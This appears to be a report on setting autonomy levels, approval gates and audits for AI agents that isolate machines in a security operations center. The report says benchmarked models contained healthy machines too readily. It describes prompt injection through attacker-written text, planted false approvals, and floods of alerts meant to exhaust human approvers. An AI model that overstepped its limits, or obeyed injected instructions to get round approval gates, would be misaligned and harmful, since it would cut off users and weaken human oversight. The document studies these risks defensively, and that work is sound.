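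|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| **DeepSeek 3.2** | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| **Gemini 3** | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

Whenever the models acted, they had correctly identified the real threat, but they often contained healthy targets as well. Barnes concludes that they could detect attacks but lacked restraint. For every model, about half or fewer of the containment actions came after it had looked up trusted evidence about the target. The overall score obscures this, and the most restrained model ranks last, because a correct containment earns a point while a wrong one loses only half a point, up to a cap. These are small samples of one type of attack, and the models are about a year old, so newer ones may be more careful.

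Barnes doesn't penalize a model for failing to contain an attack, but the design in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) does. It awards 20 points for the right containment actions and 40 for the right targets, and deducts 20 in each category if the answer is wrong or missing. On these two parts of the score, an agent that does nothing loses 40 points, while an agent that correctly chooses isolation but isolates the wrong machine breaks even. On our network, that machine could be the domain controller. A cautious agent could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other because their designers disagree about which mistake is worse.

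An accuracy score couldn't confirm that an agent is at Level 2 on Zeltser's scale, because that level depends on what the agent is permitted to do. A tester could check this more directly by setting off a convincing ransomware alert on a test domain controller, leaving the approval request unanswered and seeing whether the controller stays connected. A harder version would give the controller a workstation's name or plant a false approval for the isolation in the logs. Barnes plants similar misleading instructions in a simulation, and the most effective type influenced the models' actions in 15–25% of episodes. But those models don't need anyone's approval to act, so the simulation can't show whether an approval gate would hold. A SOC that ran the domain controller test would learn only about its own configuration, and would have to repeat the test whenever someone changed the agent's role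 in the EDR software.

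## What people do when they approve, handle exceptions or audit

When software can act in a SOC, people either approve each action beforehand, handle the cases the software refers to them, or check its actions afterward. These are the human roles at Levels 2, 3 and 4 of Zeltser's scale, and most of the other permission scales have something similar. Vendors may describe any of these roles as keeping a human "in the loop", but the roles differ greatly in how likely a person is to stop the software from taking a healthy domain controller offline.

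### Approving each isolation

An analyst who approves isolations sees a request with the machine's name, the agent's summary of the evidence and a button. The request has no time limit, and the machine isn't isolated until the analyst answers. The ransomware encrypts 200 documents a minute, so the laptop's owner loses 1,000 documents during five minutes of checking. But the analyst can prevent any wrong isolation, including that of the domain controller.

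An approval request may leave out what the analyst most needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents that work on people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect. In 80, including at least six of those 31, users had switched approvals off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A request to "isolate DC-02" likewise omits the effect, which is that nobody in the company will be able to log in.

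Even a clear request does little if the analyst has stopped reading. Gartner warns that time pressure or approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" after too many requests, can degrade approvals and leave the organization with a false sense of safety. Gartner offers no data for this, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. In our example, the analyst would no longer review the requests for most of the laptops but would still review the one for the domain controller.

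The volume of approval requests could easily be high enough to matter. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the load on enterprises at more than 3,000 alerts a day. If an agent asked to isolate a machine after only 2% of them, someone would have to answer 60 requests a day, or one every 24 minutes around the clock. Attackers could increase the volume. The Singapore document describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who wanted the domain controller taken offline might first trigger forty convincing laptop alerts, so that the analyst has stopped checking machine names by the time the request to isolate the domain controller arrives.

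Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make approvals unreliable even when there are few requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Opening the inventory to check what kind of machine "DC-02" is would be this sort of extra effort.

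It is less clear how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on tasks where an AI gave wrong advice. After adjustments for factors such as age and trust in AI, the odds that the West Point participants followed the bad advice were about 60% lower. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes in its review of earlier work that the evidence on time pressure is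 also mixed. Gartner's warning is therefore plausible, but tired analysts won't necessarily approve everything.

### How analysts treat an AI's advice

Three recent studies of security analysts did not find that analysts gave up their judgment entirely, but none of the studies tested an approval gate.

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. One of the researchers works at eSentire. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, typically what a particular command does, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only 4% were requests for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. However,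 the analysts had little choice, because the model had no access to eSentire's systems and company policy barred them from giving it confidential data, so it could not judge whether a particular laptop was under attack.

The AI in the second study had much more to work with. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant. The assistant searched the logs, looked up addresses and devices, and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action, but it couldn't change anything. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets.

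| What the assistant produced | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| **Text of the report, whole or in part** | 91% |
| **Verdict** | 67% |
| **Recommended action** | 69% |

The analysts often filed the assistant's evidence almost word for word but rejected its conclusion, so they were not simply approving its output. Much of the disagreement came from local knowledge. The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. They closed 15 of those 26 because the alerts involved a tunneling service that students at the university commonly run on their own devices, a fact that was not available through any of the assistant's tools.

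Analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets and never added an action or made one stronger. That habit would protect a healthy domain controller from being isolated by mistake, but it could also leave an infected one connected. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so it is unknown how often the analysts were right to overrule the assistant.

Analysts came to rely on the assistant because they could check its work quickly. At first it reported its lookups as text, which analysts wouldn't rely on even though it was correct. Once the assistant attached screenshots of the source pages, use rose sharply, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of later tickets. Only three tickets predate the change, so the comparison is loose. The idea still carries over well to an approval gate. A request to isolate a machine could include a screenshot of its inventory record,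 which would reveal that a machine named like a workstation is a domain controller, even if the agent's own description did not.

In the third study, which Dropzone AI supported, the Cloud Security Alliance ran a randomized experiment on Dropzone's product with 148 participants. Analysts who used the product were faster and more accurate. Their reports also stayed as detailed from the first alert to the second, while the detail in unassisted analysts' reports fell by 27%. An AI that does the tedious searching may therefore leave approvers less tired, at least over two alerts. But the Alliance's announcement mentions no cases in which the product was wrong, which are the cases approvers are meant to catch.

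Practitioners are less confident than these results might suggest. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organizations, who rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. A few admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well, people skip one review, then another, until the model is making more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it." These are perceptions, and the interviewers may have made over-reliance more prominent by raising it themselves. Still, doubt about the output is reasonable. *The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a SANS survey of 536 professionals in which 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident answers that turn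 out to be wrong.

### Where approval ends

Zeltser places the biggest change in authority at the point where people stop approving each action. A person who used to decide about each laptop now decides in advance about laptops in general, and the agent determines whether a particular machine is one of them. The agent can then act without waiting for approval, so an analyst who disagrees must notice the action, intervene and usually undo something.

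Shuja, of the vendor SIRP, divides the same range of levels differently. Shuja calls the step from Level 2 to Level 3 a "reasoning gap", where software has to form hypotheses about attacks it hasn't seen before, distinguish causes from coincidences and estimate its own uncertainty. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is a "trust threshold", where people stop approving high-impact actions. For that step, Shuja wants the software's confidence to match its measured accuracy, its architecture to enforce its limits, its decisions to be traceable, and the software to detect when a case is beyond its abilities.

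Both accounts allow software to isolate the laptop without asking at Level 3 if the organization considers that low-risk, but they disagree about what makes the step important. Zeltser's boundary depends on whether software needs approval to act, so an old playbook that automatically quarantines any workstation with recognized malware has crossed it without any reasoning. Our agent reasons through a whole investigation but doesn't cross the boundary as long as an analyst approves each isolation. Better reasoning is a good argument for giving software authority, but software gains that authority only when somebody removes the approval requirement. Zeltser's boundary is therefore more useful to a reader who wants to know who may decide.

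Unlike a single boundary, Shuja's trust threshold shows that approval can end at different times for different machines. An organization may stop requiring approval for laptop isolations years before it lets an agent touch the domain controller. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) reports a practical reason for going slowly. Two security engineers, from Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods, said at a 2026 conference that they had built their own AI assistant and soon learned that giving the model too much autonomy breaks production systems.

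An agent may also move to a higher autonomy level in practice before it does so formally. If analysts have been approving every request within three seconds for six months, removing the approval gate will barely change which machines go offline. The manager quoted by Thurner and colleagues was describing this kind of transfer of control, which no policy records. Removing the gate openly at least requires someone to decide that the agent is good enough.

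### Handling exceptions

Suppose the organization now lets the agent isolate laptops by itself but requires it to refer any decision to isolate a server to the analyst on call. The analyst no longer sees requests about laptops and may have nothing to do for hours. Then, at three in the morning, the agent refers a decision about a domain controller, with a summary of an investigation the analyst took no part in.

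The analyst can still prevent a wrong isolation of the domain controller, but can only release the laptops after they have been isolated. The time to decide on the domain controller started running out before the message arrived, so the analyst has to catch up on the case and decide it in the same few minutes.

This role fails without anyone noticing when the agent doesn't recognize an exception. The analyst never sees the alerts that the agent dismisses, or the cases where it mistakes a domain controller for a workstation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Microsoft's trial of its own product with 167 analysts, shows how this can affect the interpretation of a test. In normal use, the product closes reported emails that it judges harmless, and analysts never review them. In the trial, the analysts who could see its verdicts reviewed their whole queue of 25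 emails, including the ones it judged harmless, so they could catch mistakes that a customer's analysts would never see.

The other weakness is that people lose the skills they need to take over when automation fails. The classic source for this argument is Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial process control. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest, which mostly means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine work because something unusual has gone wrong, but operators kept up their skills by doing the routine work that is now automated. Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

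Analysts in a SOC learn what ordinary incidents look like by investigating many laptops. If an agent has taken over that work, a new recruit's first real investigation may be on the domain controller.

Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument in their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much was automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

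| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance while the automation works** | 16 | +0.51 |
| **Performance when it fails and the person takes over** | 9 | −0.34 |
| **Workload as people rate it** | 12 | −0.24 |
| **Situation awareness** | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when people had to take over. People also tended to report less work and have poorer awareness of the situation, though the workload result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the awareness result just met it. The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared automation that only analyzes information with automation that also chooses what to do (+0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeovers), but these figures come from at most six experiments.

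That finding is a problem for the SOC scales because our agent chooses an action as soon as it recommends isolation, even if an analyst must approve it or carry it out. People may therefore become worse at taking over before they give up authority, so an organization that keeps its approval gate may still lose its analysts' skills.

Jamieson and Skraaning's objection that most of the experiments tested only students applies here too. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that results differed in the three experiments with experts, but three are too few to settle the question. The meta-analysis also measured effects during experiments, not the loss of a skill over several years.

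There are more predictions than measurements of skill loss in SOCs. In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Pete Shoard of Gartner forecasts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Shoard also expects expertise in analyzing incidents to concentrate at vendors and outside providers. If that happens, a company with the right to overrule its agent might still have to ask the agent's vendor whether to do so.

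Some evidence points the other way. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 non-experts look for phishing emails or network intrusions with help from a language model. The participants did better with the help, and some of the learning lasted when they later worked alone. But they worked on each case with the model, while an exception handler doesn't see most cases, so this result supports keeping analysts involved in some of the routine work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly suggests rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

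### Auditing afterward

An auditor reads a log that might list 400 isolations from the past month, with the machine, evidence and time for each. The auditor has days to read it, but the isolations have already happened. If the agent took the domain controller offline on the 3rd, an auditor who reads about it on the 30th can only help prevent a similar mistake, by changing or withdrawing the agent's permissions.

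Few auditors will read all 400 entries. If 1% of the isolations were wrong, the rate implied by Microsoft's precision target, there would be four mistakes. An auditor who picks 20 entries at random would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Random checks are a weak way to find rare errors, though they show whether errors have become common.

If the agent wrongly isolates an employee's laptop, the employee calls the help desk, and if it wrongly isolates the domain controller, the outage is obvious without an audit. But nobody calls about an alert that the agent wrongly closed. An audit is therefore more useful when it focuses on what the agent decided not to do, which is also where the practitioners in the study by Thurner and colleagues saw the greater danger.

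The log can mislead an auditor. Before filing the report on 26 of the 108 tickets in the university SOC, the analyst deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain. The analyst may well have had good reason to be more confident, but anyone who later read those reports would find a firm conclusion and no sign that the evidence had been ambiguous. An auditor needs both the agent's original output and the version that a person signed.

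A high volume of reviews wears auditors down, as it does approvers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and notes that it can be present long before any particular failure gets through. One way to detect it is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends. A SOC could add a request to isolate a healthy test server to an analyst's queue, or a made-up record of a wrong isolation to the log. The same paper advises that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the outcomes they review. A manager whose bonus depends on the share of incidents resolved without people is a poor choice to audit the agent that resolves them.

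An audit comes too late to stop the action it reviews, so Gartner asks for other controls at this level, including quick ways to roll actions back and circuit breakers that halt an agent once it crosses a threshold. During Microsoft's two hours of false ransomware alerts, a breaker that tripped after ten isolations in an hour would have helped more than anyone reading logs. The breaker works without the auditor, however, so the person who set its threshold exercises the control.

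### Whether a person in the loop holds authority

A person can be part of the process without deciding anything. An approver has real authority over the domain controller if they can refuse, have time to do so, and can learn the facts from a source other than the agent. Without that other source, the organization has little more than a record of who clicked "approve".

An approval record can assign responsibility to someone who doesn't feel responsible. Participants told Thurner and colleagues that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. One chief information security officer asked who is responsible if a model makes a mistake, and requiring human approval doesn't settle that question by itself.

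Burak Oktenli goes further in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that when a machine acts by default under a person's supervision, nobody has really authorized an action that is over before the supervisor could step in. The commander must answer for the result without having made the decision. Oktenli is writing about weapons and military cyber operations, but the argument fits a SOC closely. The isolation at QNET took 26 seconds, which would have given a nominal supervisor almost no chance to object, so on this view nobody authorized it.

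When software isolates a workstation without asking the analyst on call, a person has still authorized the action by deciding earlier that the software could isolate workstations after a high-confidence detection. That decision may even be better than one made during the incident, because the person who made it had time to think about the consequences, while an analyst on call at night has half a minute. People have exercised authority through playbooks in this way for years, and the resulting actions are regarded as authorized.

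Oktenli accepts much of this and proposes, as a remedy, building the commander's authority into the system as a condition the machine can't get around, with more human involvement as the stakes rise. The check has to sit outside the AI model, because an attacker who can shape what the model reads may be able to override the model's own restraint. By this standard, an EDR role that can't isolate servers counts as an exercise of authority, but an instruction telling the agent to leave servers alone doesn't.

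I think the reply is essentially right that advance permission is enough for the laptop, because whoever wrote the rule could foresee nearly every way it might go wrong.

The reply is weaker for the domain controller. A rule's author can't easily know in advance whether losing logins or risking files would be worse for the company on a given night. And if the agent isolates the controller after mistaking it for a workstation, the rule never permitted that action.

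A harmful operation may also consist of steps that each look acceptable, as Oktenli points out. An agent with permission to isolate any infected laptop could isolate forty in one department within a minute, shutting the department down without breaking the rule. Someone authorized each isolation in advance, but unless the rule takes the number of isolations into account, nobody considered their combined effect.

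Oktenli proposes that, before a high-stakes action, the system pause for a limited time and abort if no one authorizes it. This default carries over less well to a security operations center than to a missile strike, where aborting prevents irreversible harm. If the action is isolating a domain controller that an attacker already holds, aborting it leaves the attacker in place.

Authority given in advance also stays in force after circumstances change. The engineer who wrote the laptop rule may have left the company two years ago, and the machines it covers may have changed since. The agent will keep isolating them even if no current employee ever decided that it should.

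## Setting a separate level for each kind of action

An agent that isolates laptops on its own but needs permission to isolate a domain controller works at two levels of autonomy. If a SOC has to assign the agent a single level, the higher one overstates its autonomy over the domain controller and the lower one understates its autonomy over laptops. A whole product or SOC is even harder to describe with a single level.

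### What one number hides

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* puts each AI system in one of four scopes. In Scope 1, a person starts the system and it can only read. In Scope 2, it can make changes, but a person approves every action. In Scope 3, it acts alone once a person has started it. In Scope 4, it starts its own work.

Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that these scopes merge whether a system can change anything with how closely people supervise it. Huang's example is an agent that monitors payments for fraud around the clock. It is read-only, as in Scope 1, but starts its own investigations, as in Scope 4. It can't block a payment, but an attacker who controlled it could use it to collect customer records in bulk.

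Huang replaces the four scopes with a nine-cell grid. One axis is whether the agent can read, write or do both, and the other is its degree of independence, which has three levels. This separates the fraud monitor from an agent that needs approval to make changes. But Huang multiplies the two positions to get a risk score from 1 to 9, which brings back the problem of using a single number. Huang considers the fraud monitor inherently less risky than a write-only agent that needs approval, yet the monitor scores 3 (1 × 3) and the other agent scores 2 (2 × 1).

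The grid also gives each agent only one label. Huang's incident response agent may isolate machines, suspend accounts and terminate processes, all with the highest degree of independence. A SOC that trusted the agent to isolate laptops but not to terminate processes couldn't express that in the label.

Reavis leaves open whether one system could be at Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others, and worries that this might make the framework unwieldy. Reavis does propose a "capability-control matrix", which would set controls for each combination of autonomy level and capability. For payments, a person would approve each transaction at Level 1, and the agent would have batch limits at Level 2 and limits on amounts and vendors at Level 3. Other controls might apply at every level, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) for an agent that runs code. Some combinations might be inadvisable,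 and Reavis asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over actions that could do irreversible harm.

Reavis doesn't set out these levels for isolating machines. A SOC following the payment example might require approval for each machine at Level 1, cap the number of machines in a plan at Level 2, and restrict the agent to certain types of machine at Level 3.

### Five kinds of action

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix sets an autonomy level for each kind of action within a workflow, such as isolating endpoints or cleaning up phishing emails. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser explains that an agent's actions differ in how much harm a mistake could do. An agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one mistake in deleting them may permanently remove a legitimate message.

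Zeltser sorts actions into five classes. The examples in the last column apply them to our agent.

| Class | What the AI does | What a mistake can cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read** | Looks up data | Changes nothing, but may expose sensitive data | Searches the logs for the laptop's recent logins |
| **Write** | Makes a change that it can reverse itself | Recoverable at a price, once someone notices | Isolates the laptop |
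| **Send** | Communicates with anyone outside the team that runs it | Nobody can unsend the message | Emails the laptop's owner |
| **Spend** | Commits money, credits or cloud capacity | The budget may be gone before anyone looks | Rents extra servers to search old logs |
| **Delete** | Removes something, or destroys a state that it can't restore itself | May be permanent | Kills the program that is encrypting files |

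Each class of action gets its own level from 0 to 4, and Zeltser calls a class paired with its level a "grant." Our agent might read at Level 4, with no approval, and write at Level 2, where a person approves each action.

Zeltser tells a write from a delete by listing every change that the action makes inside the system. The action is a write if the agent can reverse all of those changes in that system with the authority it already has. Otherwise, it is a delete. Restoring from a backup or a quarantine folder doesn't count as reversing a change, because it depends on a copy saved beforehand.

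Under this test, killing a process is a delete because the contents of its memory are lost, even if the program can start again. Quarantining a file is also a delete, while isolating an endpoint is a write. An agent therefore needs a grant that sounds more dangerous to quarantine one file on one laptop than to take the company's only domain controller offline.

This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the class isn't meant to measure the total harm. Zeltser wants whoever sets the level to consider the "blast radius" (how much damage a mistake could do) and whether someone could undo the action faster than the damage spreads. The same kind of delete can then have different levels in different workflows. An agent might be free to kill a stuck web server process but need approval to kill a suspicious program, whose memory may hold the only evidence of an attack.

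A quarantine can justify a higher autonomy level for deletions, but they still count as deletions rather than writes, because the quarantine might be misconfigured or the saved copy might have expired by the time someone needs it.

If an action belongs to two classes, the lower of their two levels applies. Suppose our agent may isolate laptops on its own within set limits (Level 3) but needs approval to send messages. A single command that isolates a laptop infected with ransomware and emails its owner would have to wait for approval while the ransomware kept running. The SOC would do better to split the command, so that the agent isolates the laptop immediately and only the email waits.

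Some actions are harder to split. When Microsoft's software isolates a Windows laptop, it also displays a notice on the laptop. The notice looks like a send, because the laptop's owner is usually outside the team that runs the agent. But it probably doesn't change the action's class, because it is built into the isolation and the rule for combined actions covers only operations that a SOC could permit separately. Two teams could easily disagree about this.

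### The endpoint isolation row

A row of the matrix identifies one workflow and records five decisions about it. Zeltser's sample row for endpoint isolation contains the following:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Workflow** | Endpoint isolation, which starts with a detection |
| **Autonomy** | Read at Level 4, write at Level 2 |
| **Accountable person** | SOC manager, with the incident response lead on call after hours |
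| **Gate** | An analyst approves each isolation. The incident response lead approves any server or more than five workstations. |
| **Residual risk and safeguard** | The agent could isolate a machine that the business depends on. Every isolation pages the lead on call, and the help desk can release a wrongly isolated machine in minutes. |
| **Reevaluation and expiration** | Two false isolations in a quarter keep the agent at Level 2 or return it there. A quarter of accurate isolations can justify Level 3, limited to high-confidence detections and five workstations per incident. The row expires on the organization's default date. |

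The promotion would speed up the response on our laptop but give the agent no new power over the domain controller, because actions on servers would still need the lead's approval.

Three months of accurate isolations may be weak evidence, though. If the agent isolates only ten machines in that time, and each isolation has a 10% chance of being wrong, it still has about a 35% chance of a perfect record (0.9¹⁰). A SOC with hundreds of isolations would learn far more in the same period.

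The approval gate also makes the agent look more accurate than it is. If the agent asks to isolate 50 healthy laptops and an analyst refuses every time, the record shows no false isolations. Those 50 refusals are the best available evidence of what the agent would do without an analyst, so the SOC should count them before removing the gate.

The accountable person decides whether to renew, raise or lower a grant. Zeltser assigns this duty to a job, so it passes to whoever holds the job next. For human responders, Google Cloud similarly advises deciding before an incident who is accountable for the final decision to "flip the kill switch", and having leadership approve the arrangement.

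The expiration date guards against permissions that outlast the circumstances they were meant for. On that date, the accountable person has to review the agent's recent record and decide whether the agent should keep the permission, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix, as Zeltser describes it, lists small, reversible actions that software may take at machine speed, each with a named approver and a documented way to undo it. A human must approve any other action before it runs. Isolating an ordinary laptop would probably qualify for the list, but isolating the domain controller would not. Fuller's approach requires fewer decisions, but it doesn't have Zeltser's separate levels for an agent that only recommends an action and one that carries it out after approval.

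### Two writes with very different consequences

Isolating the laptop and isolating the domain controller both belong to the write class, so the written limits have to distinguish between them. The sample row does this by requiring the incident response lead's approval to isolate any server. Microsoft similarly restricts automatic isolation to workstations.

Actions on servers may need further distinctions. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) describes Microsoft's partial containment, which covers domain controllers, DNS servers and DHCP servers. Partial containment would normally count as a write too. A SOC might let an agent partially contain a domain controller by itself but require approval for full isolation. The row would then have to describe two limits within one class.

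*Stop Defender isolating Domain Controllers* (IanFlood, 2025), an administrator's forum post, illustrates what can happen without a suitable limit. Microsoft's software reportedly kept isolating the organization's domain controllers because of the same detection rule. The administrator set the alerts to resolve automatically, but someone still had to release the machines manually. This single account is unconfirmed and doesn't establish who configured the isolation, but it does show that closing an alert doesn't always undo the action it triggered.

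Zeltser's test for a write can also classify the same isolation command differently on two laptops. An agent can normally reconnect an isolated laptop through the EDR software, but if the laptop is behind a full VPN tunnel, the agent may be unable to send the release command. Someone may then have to run Microsoft's release script on the laptop, and each copy of the script works on only one device and expires after three days. Read strictly, the test makes isolating this laptop a delete.

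Isolating the domain controller could cause a similar problem. If the agent's own account logs in through that controller, the isolation might lock the agent out of the console it needs to undo it. The action would then count as a delete on this network, but as a write on a network where the agent can log in some other way. Zeltser's classes depend on what the agent can reverse in practice, so a SOC can't assign them from a product's list of commands alone.

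Microsoft warns that isolating a server that runs its Hyper-V software also disconnects every virtual machine on that server. If one of them is the domain controller, the incident response lead could approve the isolation without seeing the controller named in the request. A useful limit would cover everything the command disconnects, including machines it doesn't name.

The effect of the five-workstation limit depends on how the SOC groups alerts into incidents. Suppose a faulty update produces false alarms on forty laptops. If the SIEM treats them as one incident, the agent has to ask before isolating the sixth. If the SIEM opens a separate incident for each laptop, the agent can isolate all forty without exceeding its limit, provided the false alarms count as high-confidence detections. An hourly limit across all incidents would prevent this.

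Attackers can also try to use the agent's permissions. Zeltser warns that text from outsiders may contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into acting for an attacker. He recommends requiring approval for high-impact actions in such workflows or tightening their limits. His examples are emails and web pages, but our agent also reads file names and commands that an attacker may have written. The cap on workstations would limit the damage from unwanted isolations, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from making the agent search for confidential data. Even read actions at Level 4 therefore need limits on which data the agent can reach.

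No standard set of limits will suit every network. CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025) notes that having backup or redundant devices makes an interruption less likely. A company with three working domain controllers might reasonably let an agent isolate one of them. That would be reckless in our example, where every login depends on a single machine.

### Whether 25 grants are still a shared vocabulary

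Five classes and five levels give 25 possible grants, which is a manageable number of terms. But a workflow that uses all five classes can combine them in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways, even before any limits are added. Few people will remember what a particular combination means, so a row can't serve as a quick label the way "Level 3" was supposed to.

The combinations also don't form a single ranking. Suppose one agent reads at Level 4 and writes at Level 2, while another reads at Level 2 and writes at Level 3. The first can search more freely and the second can act more freely, so neither has more autonomy overall. This makes products harder to compare, but a single number would hide the difference.

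A row describes what one organization permits, so the same product can have different rows at two companies. Vendors could still state which grants their products support, and buyers could ask, for example, whether a product can isolate workstations by itself but require a person's approval to isolate a server. The answer would be more useful than the product's overall level. But "write at Level 3" still needs stated limits, because without them it could cover five workstations or every machine in the company.

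Reavis considers reducing the scale to three levels: human-controlled, bounded autonomy and broad autonomy. With Zeltser's five classes, this would leave 15 grants. But the "human-controlled" level might then include both an agent that recommends isolating a machine and one that isolates it after approval. Only the second needs write access to the EDR software, and it could misuse that access if the approval gate failed. The extra levels seem worth keeping inside a SOC, even if three would be enough for a conversation with the board.

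### The row and the number under the three tests

The table compares Zeltser's Level 3, quoted alone, with the isolation row after its promotion.

| Test | "Level 3" alone | The completed row |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may decide to isolate the laptop?** | The agent, within unspecified limits | The agent, after a high-confidence detection, for up to five workstations per incident |
| **Who may decide to isolate the domain controller?** | Unknown | The incident response lead |
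| **Who can stop or reverse an isolation?** | An unnamed person, for exceptions only | The lead can refuse to isolate the domain controller, and the help desk can release the laptop |
| **Who answers for the result?** | Unknown | The SOC manager, with the lead on call after hours |

The row does much better on all three tests, but it still has gaps. The help desk can release a wrongly isolated laptop in minutes, which is probably soon enough. But it may not be able to release the domain controller if its staff can't log in. The SOC would need an emergency account that doesn't depend on the controller, and the sample row doesn't require one.

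Accountability is also less clear at night. The sample entry lists the SOC manager and the lead on call, but doesn't specify whether the lead takes over responsibility or only acts for the manager. The lead also approves server isolations, so if one takes the domain controller offline overnight, the lead may have to judge whether their own approval was a mistake.

The most serious gap is the lack of accountability for isolations that should have happened but didn't. The accountable person answers for the AI's actions, and the sample row lists only wrong isolations as a risk and as a reason to reduce the agent's autonomy. If the agent dismisses real ransomware on the domain controller, it stays within its limits and no error is recorded against it. The SOC could even raise its autonomy level because it rarely asks to isolate anything. A SOC could fix this by counting missed attacks against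 the agent and naming someone to answer for them, including the files lost while a request waits for approval.

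## How a level becomes a permission in the tools

A completed matrix row has no effect on the domain controller until someone turns it into settings, and vendors' settings rarely match the published levels. In Microsoft Defender, an administrator can choose a level that supposedly requires approval for all remediation, but the software may still isolate a laptop without approval.

### Microsoft Defender's five automation levels

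Defender's levels apply to a feature that automatically investigates alerts and deals with any malicious files it finds. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five settings. "Full" remediates threats without approval. Three "semi" settings require approval, one for files in core system folders, one for files outside temporary folders, and one for all files. "No automated response" turns the investigation off. Approval requests that nobody answers lapse after seven days, which has the same effect as rejecting them.

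The default depends on when the customer signed up. Customers who joined on or after August 16, 2020 and have no device groups start at full automation, while older customers start at a level that requires approval for all files. Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers using it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers at lower levels. The figure doesn't measure how often the software removed harmless files.

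Automatic attack disruption, a different Defender feature, isolates the laptop. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption still acts without manual approval on machines with a semi setting, and an administrator who wants to exempt a group has to choose "no automated response". Yet Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes the strictest semi setting as requiring approval for all remediation actions. Both statements can be true if isolation doesn't count as remediation, but an administrator who read only the label would probably expect an approval request before the laptop went offline.

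On our laptop, a request to quarantine the ransomware file could wait days for approval while the isolation happens immediately. This is defensible because Zeltser's matrix classes quarantining a file as a delete and isolating a machine as a write. But a SOC that wants an analyst to approve each isolation would have to exempt its laptops and build the approval step in another tool, because Microsoft's instructions include exemptions but no option to require approval. Exempting a device group also turns off its automated investigation.

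Only a global or security administrator can change a device group's level. Turning attack disruption off for the whole organization takes a support request to Microsoft. Defender's Action Center lists pending and completed actions, and Microsoft adds a tag and a yellow banner to any incident in which attack disruption has acted.

The level applies to a device group, and a machine joins a group by matching a rule about its name, domain, tags or operating system. If it matches several groups, it joins only the one with the highest rank, according to Microsoft's *Create and manage device groups*. Renaming a laptop or reordering the groups can therefore change what the software may do to that laptop, even if nobody has changed a group's level. Changes to a group can take several minutes to apply. The isolation at QNET was complete 128 seconds after the first alert, so administrators can't rely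 on changing the level to stop an isolation in progress.

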